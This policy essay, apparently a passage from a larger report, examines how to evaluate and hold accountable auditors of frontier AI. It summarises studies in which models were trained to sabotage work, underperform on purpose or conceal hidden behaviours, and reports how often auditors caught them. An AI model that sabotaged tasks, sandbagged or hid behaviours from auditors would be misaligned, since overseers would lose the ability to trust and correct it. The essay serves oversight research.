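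This failure occurred partly because the auditors ran out of time to try their best method on every model. Later analysis suggested that this method would have exposed the second underperformer. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

Anthropic got a much better result on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two normal versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur.

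On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but it lost those examples when it averaged its scores and summarised the transcripts. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is a strong reason to review working papers, at least when an AI system has written the summary. The experiment provides little evidence about models that hide their behaviour, because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to conceal anything.

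#### Larger tests

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into a model in four different ways. An investigating agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

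The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58 per cent. Two months later, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported that training models to describe their own learned behaviours worked better than any earlier tool on the same set.

The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for an auditing agent that looked for planted biases in models built for clinical use. The agent recovered racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. An auditor's score on planted flaws therefore depends partly on how the flaws were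 planted, so scores from different tests are not comparable.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the most human auditors. In it, 25 people looked for planted flaws in records of AI safety research. They had 90 minutes for each record, AI assistance and the ability to run experiments. An auditor who had a chance to find a particular flaw fully identified it only 17 per cent of the time.

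False alarms were common too. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51 per cent of the altered records and 31 per cent of the clean ones. Half of the records in a test may be bad, but the share in ordinary work is presumably much lower. If one record in 100 were bad, then in every 1,000 records the auditors would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about 307, so only about one alarm in 60 would be real.

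#### What the scores are worth

Planting flaws is the only check that gives a real detection rate, but researchers can plant only the flaws they think of. Auditors in an experiment also know that something may be wrong, so they are likely to look harder than usual. The owner of a guide could reduce this problem by slipping an altered model into a routine audit. A few people at the developer would need to know, as in the bank tests, and somebody would have to tell the auditors before they published anything.

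Scores from small tests are also imprecise. If an auditor finds eight of ten planted flaws, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If the auditor finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A test with ten flaws is therefore too small to rank two decent auditors, though it can identify a terrible one.

The test models also have to stay private. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs for other researchers to use. Those models are useful for developing tools but much less so for examining an auditor who may have practised on them.

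### Sending in a second team

A second team with the same access can repeat the audit on the same version of the model. If the two teams reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong, and their notes should help show which. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits to inspect auditors, and using agreement between auditors as one measure of quality. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both teams may have missed the same thing.

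#### Estimating how many flaws both teams missed

*Capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals they cannot see all at once, can also be used to estimate the number of flaws. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch another batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose auditor A finds 12 flaws and auditor B finds 10, and six of them are the same. B found six of A's 12, so B seems to catch about half of what there is to find. If B's 10 flaws are half of the total, the total is 20. In general,

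estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so they probably missed about four.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range that reaches up to about 25 flaws in total, so the auditors may have missed anywhere from none to nine. The estimate also depends on how they count flaws. It would change, for example, if A listed three prompts that exploit one weakness as three flaws. The auditors need to agree on what makes two flaws the same, preferably before they compare lists.

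#### Why a shared guide makes the estimate too low

The method assumes that auditor B is no more likely to find a flaw if auditor A has found it. This assumption fails when both auditors have the same guide, because they use it to decide where to look.

Suppose the model really has 40 flaws, of which the guide covers 20. A finds 60 per cent of the flaws that the guide covers, B finds 50 per cent, and neither finds any others. A then has 12 flaws, B has 10, and the expected overlap is six (60 per cent of 50 per cent of 20). These are the same figures as in the first example, so the formula again gives a total of 20, which is the number of flaws that the guide covers. The auditors have now missed 24 flaws instead of four, and they could not tell this from their results.

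The formula still underestimates the total, though by less, when the guide only steers auditors towards some flaws. This also happens without a guide, since some flaws are easier for everybody to find. Suppose 20 of the 40 flaws are obvious, and each auditor finds 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Each auditor then finds 20 flaws, about 16 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of about 24.

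The estimate can also be too high. If A tests mostly biology and B mostly cybersecurity, they will share few findings even if both are thorough. With two shared flaws instead of six, the formula would give a total of 60. But if both teams followed the same guide on the same claim, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

#### Evidence of shared blind spots

In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, between three and six people examined each record, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 planted flaws. One record contained six flaws. Four of its five auditors fully identified the same flaw, and the fifth partly identified it. One auditor also partly identified a second flaw, but nobody identified the other four. If two auditors who found only the first flaw had used capture-recapture to estimate the total, they would have calculated (1 × 1) ÷ 1 = 1 and concluded that they had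 found everything.

Those auditors had all received the same two AI-written audits of the record, which may have led them to the flaw, although it may just have been easy to see. *AuditBench* has better evidence of how a shared document can affect an audit. When the investigating agent could read summaries of earlier automated conversations with the model, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. In runs where it used the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as in ordinary runs, and in half of those runs its questions were about ideas taken from the summaries.

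The summaries also changed which behaviours the agent found. In 41 of 64 runs, it identified models that give in to mistaken users, up from 17 without the summaries. For models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. The comparison with a testing guide is loose, because a guide gives general advice rather than findings about one model, but a guide could plausibly change what busy human auditors find in a similar way.

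One remedy is to withhold the guide from the second team, or at least to have that team search for a fixed time before reading it. Another is to combine human and AI auditors, which tend to miss different things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test question whose official answer came from a program that left out two samples, an omission the question didn't mention. Human experts missed the fault, but five AI models caught it.

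Mixing auditors doesn't remove every blind spot. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled all the human and AI reports, 13 of the 33 flaws still weren't fully identified. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors that both people and AI agents miss are especially dangerous because they lead to false confidence. The argument is about AI systems that do safety research, but it also applies to auditors who delegate their reading to an AI assistant. If every audit firm uses the same assistant, a second team may add less than a client would expect for the fee.

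### Waiting for incidents

Real incidents reveal flaws that experimenters did not have to invent. After an incident, a reviewer can check the audit to see what the auditor knew. The auditor may have missed the flaw or reported it to a developer who did nothing. The developer may have changed the model after the test, or the contract may have excluded that part of the system. Only a missed flaw clearly counts against the auditor's ability to detect flaws. This is another reason for reports to state the model version tested and the scope of the audit.

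Serious incidents are also too rare to be much use for comparing auditors. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident after a careful audit and a 6 per cent chance after a careless one. Over ten years, with five models each, the careful auditor should expect one incident and the careless auditor three. But the careful auditor has about a one in four chance of two or more, and the careless auditor has about a one in five chance of no more than one. Luck could easily reverse their reputations, and by then both auditors would have changed their methods and moved on to different models.

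Smaller failures provide faster feedback. When someone publishes a new way past an audited model's safeguards, the auditor can check whether the audit had found it and, if not, whether the recommended tests could have. Published attacks are probably easier to find than those criminals keep secret, so an auditor who had found most of the published ones may still have missed the worst attacks. A year with no published attacks is even weaker evidence of a good audit, since successful attackers have no reason to tell anyone.

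### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate an audit by what the auditor could examine and for how long. The level indicates how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | The auditor found no glaring problems, but took most of the company's statements on trust. |
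| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Months at least | The auditor can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The auditor can catch most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception. |
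| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | The auditor can detect deliberate deception, apart from completely new techniques. |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon.

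The levels make it harder to pass off a short test as a thorough audit. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, for example, would be long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also requires interviews across the company, and OpenAI's conditions on what its employees may say would make it hard to claim the level without qualification.

There is little direct evidence for the scale, and nobody appears to have tested whether an AAL-2 audit finds more than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. The idea of levels comes from financial auditing, which distinguishes "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and the top level is based on the verification of arms control treaties. The paper that proposed the scale calls the levels "preliminary sketches" that need more rigorous definition.

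The planted-flaw experiments suggest that deeper access helps less than one might expect. In the AISI test, permission to train the models raised the number of correct classifications only from one to two. In *AuditBench*, tools that examined a model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models, but never as much as the best prompting tools. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the internals tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. A more capable agent might have made better use of them.

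These experiments tested only part of what the higher levels offer. Much of the extra access at AAL-2 is to documents and people, but none of the experiments included a doctored log or a false statement in an interview. Somebody could run such a test with fairly few resources, and it would provide direct evidence on the claim that AAL-2 catches selective reporting.

Until then, an assurance level is best read as describing what the auditor could have seen, because a poor auditor with excellent access can still miss the looser filter. A report would be more informative if it gave the auditor's recent detection and false-alarm rates next to the level.

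### ISO/IEC 42006 and proficiency testing

Two existing ways of checking auditors and laboratories could also help, although neither was designed for frontier AI. One is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to handle its AI work. According to ISO (2025), it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Certifiers use it when they check companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

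IEC (2025), joint publisher of ISO/IEC 42006, says the standard is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, points out that the market is new and that certifiers' staff therefore need specific competence criteria. Such criteria would be useful for the part of a frontier audit that deals with governance questions, such as who can overrule a safety warning.

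ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't measure whether a certifier can find out if a model is safe. A certifier can establish that a company has a sound procedure for testing its safeguards without attacking any of them, so a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that the company's model is safe.

Laboratory proficiency testing comes closer. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the correct value. Suppose the samples are water containing 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the organiser sets the acceptable spread at 1 microgram per litre. A laboratory that reports 13.5 is 3.5 spreads away from the correct value. By the usual convention, a result more than three spreads away is a failure, and the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

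An organiser could send the same altered model to several audit teams, along with some unaltered ones, and compare the teams' detection and false-alarm rates. No public scheme of this kind seems to exist for frontier AI auditors. Such a proficiency test would show whether a team can find known types of flaw and whether different teams get similar results. But unlike a laboratory testing for lead, an auditor often has to discover what kind of problem to look for. Proficiency tests also leave out most of a real engagement, including negotiations over access, pressure from the client, and the choice of what to examine.

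A proficiency round could also repeat, on a larger scale, the comparison of teams with and without a draft guide. The organiser would give the restricted guide to a random half of the teams and only the public companion to the rest. The planted flaws would have to include several that the guide doesn't cover, or the round would reward teams for checking only what the guide covers.

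## Holding auditors and the authors of guidance to account

Test scores for auditors matter only if somebody can act on them. American financial auditors answer to the PCAOB, the regulator whose inspection plans leaked to KPMG. AI auditors have no such regulator, although California has passed laws to register and designate them and the FRONTIER Act would license them. Whoever writes a restricted guide needs checking too, because outsiders can't read it to point out its mistakes.

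### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the audit firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and then collapsed. The board inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 listed companies and once every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

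Inspectors read the working papers of selected audits instead of repeating the audits. They choose most of these audits for their apparent risk and a few at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. In 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms, whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. They most often looked at how the auditor had checked revenue.

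The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The audited company's accounts may still have been correct. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a finding.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
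| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors target risky audits, so these rates probably overstate how often the firms do bad work. They are also a poor way to rank firms. EY's 5 per cent in 2025 was three audits and KPMG's 13 per cent was eight, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

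### Why some criticisms stay unpublished

Inspectors also criticise a firm's quality control, such as how it supervises staff or checks its own independence. The PCAOB leaves these criticisms out of the public report at first. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the criticisms stay confidential permanently by law. Otherwise the board publishes them. In March 2026 the PCAOB released withheld parts of one report for this reason, and in September it released parts of two more.

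The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, and the promise of secrecy makes it easier to admit them. But a company that hires an auditor during those 12 months can't read the criticism in the public report, and investors can't tell a firm with good controls from one that fixes bad controls every year just before the deadline.

A regulator of AI auditors could copy the idea with a period shorter than 12 months, because a developer may release several models in that time, each audited by the firm whose methods the regulator has criticised. Three months would be more sensible, with immediate notice to the developers and officials who rely on that firm's work.

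### Does inspection improve audits?

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 8 per cent in 2025. EY told Ho and Flook that its own result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), casts doubt on the results. It projects a 2025 rate of 14 or 17 per cent from the trend of earlier years, depending on the starting year. It puts the odds of such a large one-year fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The fall must therefore reflect a real change, but that change could have been in the auditors or the inspectors.

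The post casts doubt on the inspectors because the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget had also fallen by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and fines halved, though the board had finished most of the 37 cases before its chair was forced out in July.

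The dates of the inspection reports add to the suspicion. The board gave all the Big Four reports the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates span nine weeks. A firm that objects to a draft finding has 30 days to ask the board to change it, and can then ask the SEC for a review. Both steps are private. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but says this is speculation.

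In October the PCAOB's staff reported that audits had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. That doesn't settle whether audits really improved, because the evidence comes from the inspectors whose strictness is in doubt. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 per cent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. Canada's results therefore showed a similar improvement and then barely changed, but CPAB inspects a different mix of firms. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* notes that international audit regulators warn against reading much into yearly changes, because inspectors don't choose representative samples.

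The PCAOB could check fairly cheaply whether its inspectors have become more lenient. It could give current inspectors some files from 2023, mixed with new ones and without the original grades. If they passed many of the audits that their predecessors had failed, the standard would have slipped. The board could keep the files secret and publish only the two groups' failure rates.

Academic studies look for signs of better auditing other than deficiency rates. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. It compared those working in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those working in countries that did not. The auditors exposed to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating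 earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that inspection improves auditing.

DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied audits of companies' internal controls in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* When inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained errors, and charged higher fees. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the staggered start of inspections and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, although that trust could have been mistaken.

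These studies make it likely that inspection helps, but they don't show how much. They also concern financial auditing, which has detailed public standards, so an inspector can check, for example, whether an auditor confirmed a bank balance. Inspectors of AI audits would more often have to make judgments, such as whether a red team was imaginative enough.

### Registering, designating and licensing AI auditors

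California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Both differ from the 2025 drafts. SB 813, for example, now gives the job of designating auditors to the state's Government Operations Agency instead of the attorney general. The table compares the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the two laws as a legal summary on Mondaq describes them.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
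|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; compulsory for covered audits from 2029 | Law; voluntary | Bill |
| What auditors must supply | Their services, credentials and operating procedure | Proof of expertise in assessing AI risks | Proof of independence and a full plan of methods |
| Continuing duties | Report material changes within 90 days; keep records for ten years | Report every year on methods, governance and funding | Assess the developer at least every six months |
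| Main sanction | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Suspension or termination of designation | Loss of licence |

AB 1405 mostly concerns auditors' independence. An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

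The law covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with California law. It may not cover evaluations that developers commission for their own purposes, including some embedded assessments. Registration is also weak evidence of skill, because an incompetent firm can describe its services accurately and have no conflicts of interest.

Designation under SB 813 requires more, though how much more depends on criteria that the agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish. Designated auditors will have to summarise their methods for the agency and the legislature each year. A firm that uses a restricted guide could name the edition and describe its general approach without listing any attacks. Virginia is at an earlier stage than California. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Virginia has asked a legislative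 commission to study the licensing of AI auditors.

#### Losing a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act covers methods in much more detail. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methodologies, its staff's qualifications, and its plan for keeping up with changes in AI. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every element of that plan adequate. Expert panels could advise on granting and revoking licences.

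The U.S. House of Representatives text lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The auditor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The auditor departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified fails to meet the bill's safety standard.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
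- It has failed to comply with its duties under section 5.

The fourth ground has an exception for an auditor that identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, if the failure happened only because the developer didn't make the repair. The exception is fair to an auditor whose client ignored a warning. But it also rewards an auditor for listing every weakness it can imagine, since any warning might later protect its licence. Developers would then have to find the important warnings in a long list, and some would miss them.

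Because attacks can go out of date in months, obsolete methods are an unusually good reason to revoke a licence. But if the Under Secretary also writes the restricted guide, an IVO that relied on it could lose its licence when the guide became obsolete. The Under Secretary would then have to admit that the government's advice was out of date, and might prefer to leave both the advice and the licence alone. An expert panel that had no part in writing the guide should decide whether an IVO's methods are obsolete.

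Revocation is also a blunt penalty. If only three firms held licences, revoking one could leave that firm's clients without an audit for months. The Under Secretary might therefore hesitate to do it, and the firm might count on that. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on when to require corrective action instead, and those rules would matter a great deal, because section 5 contains no fine for auditors and protects them from most lawsuits.

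#### Checking the work again

Section 5(h) would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce an earlier finding, check repairs or examine a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary could also ask for an IVO's full report and supporting materials. Together these powers would allow something like a PCAOB inspection.

They would not require one, however. The PCAOB has to inspect and publish on a schedule, while a busy or friendly Under Secretary could go years without reproducing anything. The bill also doesn't require a different auditor to do the repeat, and a team that reruns its test will probably miss the same flaw. The regulations could fix both problems by requiring a second team to reproduce a minimum share of assessments, some of them chosen at random.

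The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new firms out, and how independent they are from the AI industry. It would not have to cover how well they audit. Adding results from planted-flaw tests would give Congress a much better idea of whether having a licence shows that an IVO can audit well.

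### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the White House accord and both parts of the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor. Section 4 of the bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and the developer from making payment depend on the results. An auditor could still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

That interest can be large. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing about $52 million a year in a dispute over the accounts. Accenture's role at Anthropic raises the same worry on a smaller scale, because even a scrupulous embedded team works for a company that promotes Anthropic's tools to its corporate customers and profits from the sales.

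METR refused payment for its review of the Hugging Face attack, which makes its findings more credible. But it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and read the transcripts. Few organisations can afford to work for nothing, and those funded by donations depend on their donors instead.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion.

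By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, a $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level, or a few years of auditing at the top levels.

Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund and rotate assessors between companies. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference. Their plan is weakest at the start, because they would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to set up the fund. A developer that disliked an assessor could also threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but whoever controls the budget could still apply pressure. Public companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, and the SEC still cut the PCAOB's budget.

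*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence for not letting clients choose and pay their auditors. It reports an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Later they added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

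The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central payment contributed. Repeating a smoke measurement is also far easier than repeating a safeguard test. Still, the result is strong enough that somebody should try the same combination of changes on AI audits. The companies in the White House accord could take a smaller step immediately by letting the independent board committee that receives the findings also choose the auditor and set the fee. In American listed companies, a committee of independent directors already hires the financial auditor, to keep the choice away from the executives.

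### Staff who move and staff who talk

Auditors and developers recruit from the same small group of people, which affects independence as well as secrecy. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has reason to soften criticism of its safeguards, and one who used to work there may still own shares. Shares worth $2 million would matter far more to that tester than an audit fee.

AB 1405's 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to its auditor. It doesn't stop an auditor from joining the developer the day after signing the report, at least as Mondaq summarises the law. In American financial auditing, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. An equivalent for AI could cover a developer's head of safety. Testers should also have to disclose job talks with a company they are auditing,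 and either sell any shares in it or stay off the audit.

An auditor's independence also depends on what the developer's employees can tell it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, the company added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. The first reports said the three were accused of passing material to an outside safety organisation but did not identify the material or the organisation,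 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that communicating with METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI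 risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It didn't, and METR was among the organisations that signed embedded-assessment agreements in November. But the researchers' other fear, that colleagues would become reluctant to speak, is plausible whichever account is true. An employee who reads only the news would conclude that talking to an auditor can end a career, and wouldn't know which statements to avoid.

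The developer and auditor would both benefit from agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, on what staff may discuss freely, what needs approval and who gives it. A company that dismissed someone over a conversation with the auditor would then have to identify the rule the person broke, and an independent board committee could check that claim. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access to a developer's personnel, but section 5 doesn't protect those people from punishment for what they say. Trahan's revision could add that protection.

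### Who checks the guide's author

In September, 20 organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits and to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) published their letter. If Congress agrees, a government office may write the restricted guide. Officials have less reason than developers to make tests easy, but they can still be careless, out of date or under political pressure.

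Cleared outside reviewers are the most direct check because they can read the whole document. An author who can choose the reviewers and decline to renew them will tend to get agreeable ones, so another body, such as the GAO or a scientific academy, should appoint them for fixed terms. The PCAOB's 12-month rule could also be adapted to apply to the author instead of the auditors. Reviewers would give the author their criticisms privately, and any problem the author hadn't fixed within three months would become public, except for the attack methods themselves.

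Legislators have more power than reviewers but less time and technical knowledge. They can demand documents, question officials under oath and cut budgets. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that Congress could probably obtain the PCAOB's confidential inspection records, but observes that its oversight of the board has been weak for years. Legislators would probably oversee a testing guide in a similar way, neglecting it for long periods and then holding a burst of hearings after a disaster or an election. If the GAO were required to read the guide every year, oversight would depend less on whether legislators were interested.

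#### A log of departures

Auditors' records of where they departed from the guide, collected across many audits, would show the author which advice is failing. Suppose auditors replace the same recommended test in 18 of 40 audits, and in 15 of those 18 they report that models now recognise the test. The author then needs to rewrite it, whatever the reviewers thought of it.

The log also shows whether the guide is advisory in practice. If no auditor departs from it in 40 audits, they may agree with all of it, but they are more likely to be afraid to disagree. A court might then treat the guide as a rule. The full log has to stay restricted because it describes which attacks work better, but the number of departures, the general reasons for them and the number that led to a revision can be public.

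Auditors will fill in the log honestly only if doing so can't hurt them. So someone other than the official who grants licences should receive it and remove the firms' names before passing it on.

#### Appeals

A developer needs some way to object that a test was unfair, but it can't argue against a guide it hasn't read. It should be able to challenge the finding instead. An independent expert who has the guide could examine the relevant section, give the developer a summary that reveals no attack method, and decide whether the test supported the conclusion. If the penalty is serious, the developer's lawyers should be able to read that section under a court order.

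Under the PCAOB's process, only the inspected firm can ask for a change, so every appeal is a request for a milder report. A similar process could weaken the guide over several years, even if each decision seemed reasonable. Auditors and cleared reviewers should be able to appeal too, and the author should publish the number of appeals, who brought them and how many succeeded. If the PCAOB had been able to publish such figures, outsiders would have a much better idea of what happened to the Big Four's results in 2025.

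#### Publication after a fixed period

The author could publish each edition of the guide two years after replacing it. Critics could then compare the old advice with what attackers were doing at the time and with the audits that relied on it. The main benefit would come earlier, because people write more carefully when they know that others will eventually read their work.

Some passages will still be dangerous after two years. The author should have to give the outside reviewers a reason for withholding each one, and ask again every year. If publication needs a special decision instead, it probably won't happen. This check still comes too late for anyone harmed in the meantime.

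### The case that secret guidance can't be accountable

A critic could accept all these measures and still object that accountability requires people whom the guide's author didn't choose and can't silence. Cleared reviewers have signed an agreement not to talk. Legislators hear about problems mainly from the public, who can't see the guide. An appeal deals with one case, and publication comes after the fact. Financial audit inspections have public standards and regular reports, which make them far more open than a restricted guide would be, yet outsiders still can't tell whether the Big Four improved or their inspectors became more lenient.

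The critic has a real example in American surveillance law. From 2006 a secret court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, under a reading of the law that the public wasn't allowed to see. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. In 2011 two of them, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining. Judges and legislators with full access had let the programme run for seven years by the time Edward Snowden made it public in 2013 by leaking a court order. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it.

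A shared restricted guide is less accountable than a public one, but more accountable than leaving each firm to its own private advice. Without the guide, auditors would still use attack methods and keep them private, as testing firms do now. Each firm's advice would be unwritten, with no outside reviewers, expiry date or log.

A guide also differs from the phone programme because outsiders can check its results, provided that someone independent runs the planted-flaw comparison of teams with and without it. If the teams with the guide found, say, 60 per cent of the flaws and the others found 40, readers could understand that result without seeing any attack methods. The critic can fairly answer that readers must then trust whoever plants the flaws, who may share the author's blind spots. Rotating that job among rival groups, including some that oppose the guide, would make this objection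 much weaker.

The reply can justify keeping advice secret, but not a pass mark or a duty, however well the rule performs on average. An author who relies on it must also keep showing that the guide helps, and abandon the guide if it doesn't.
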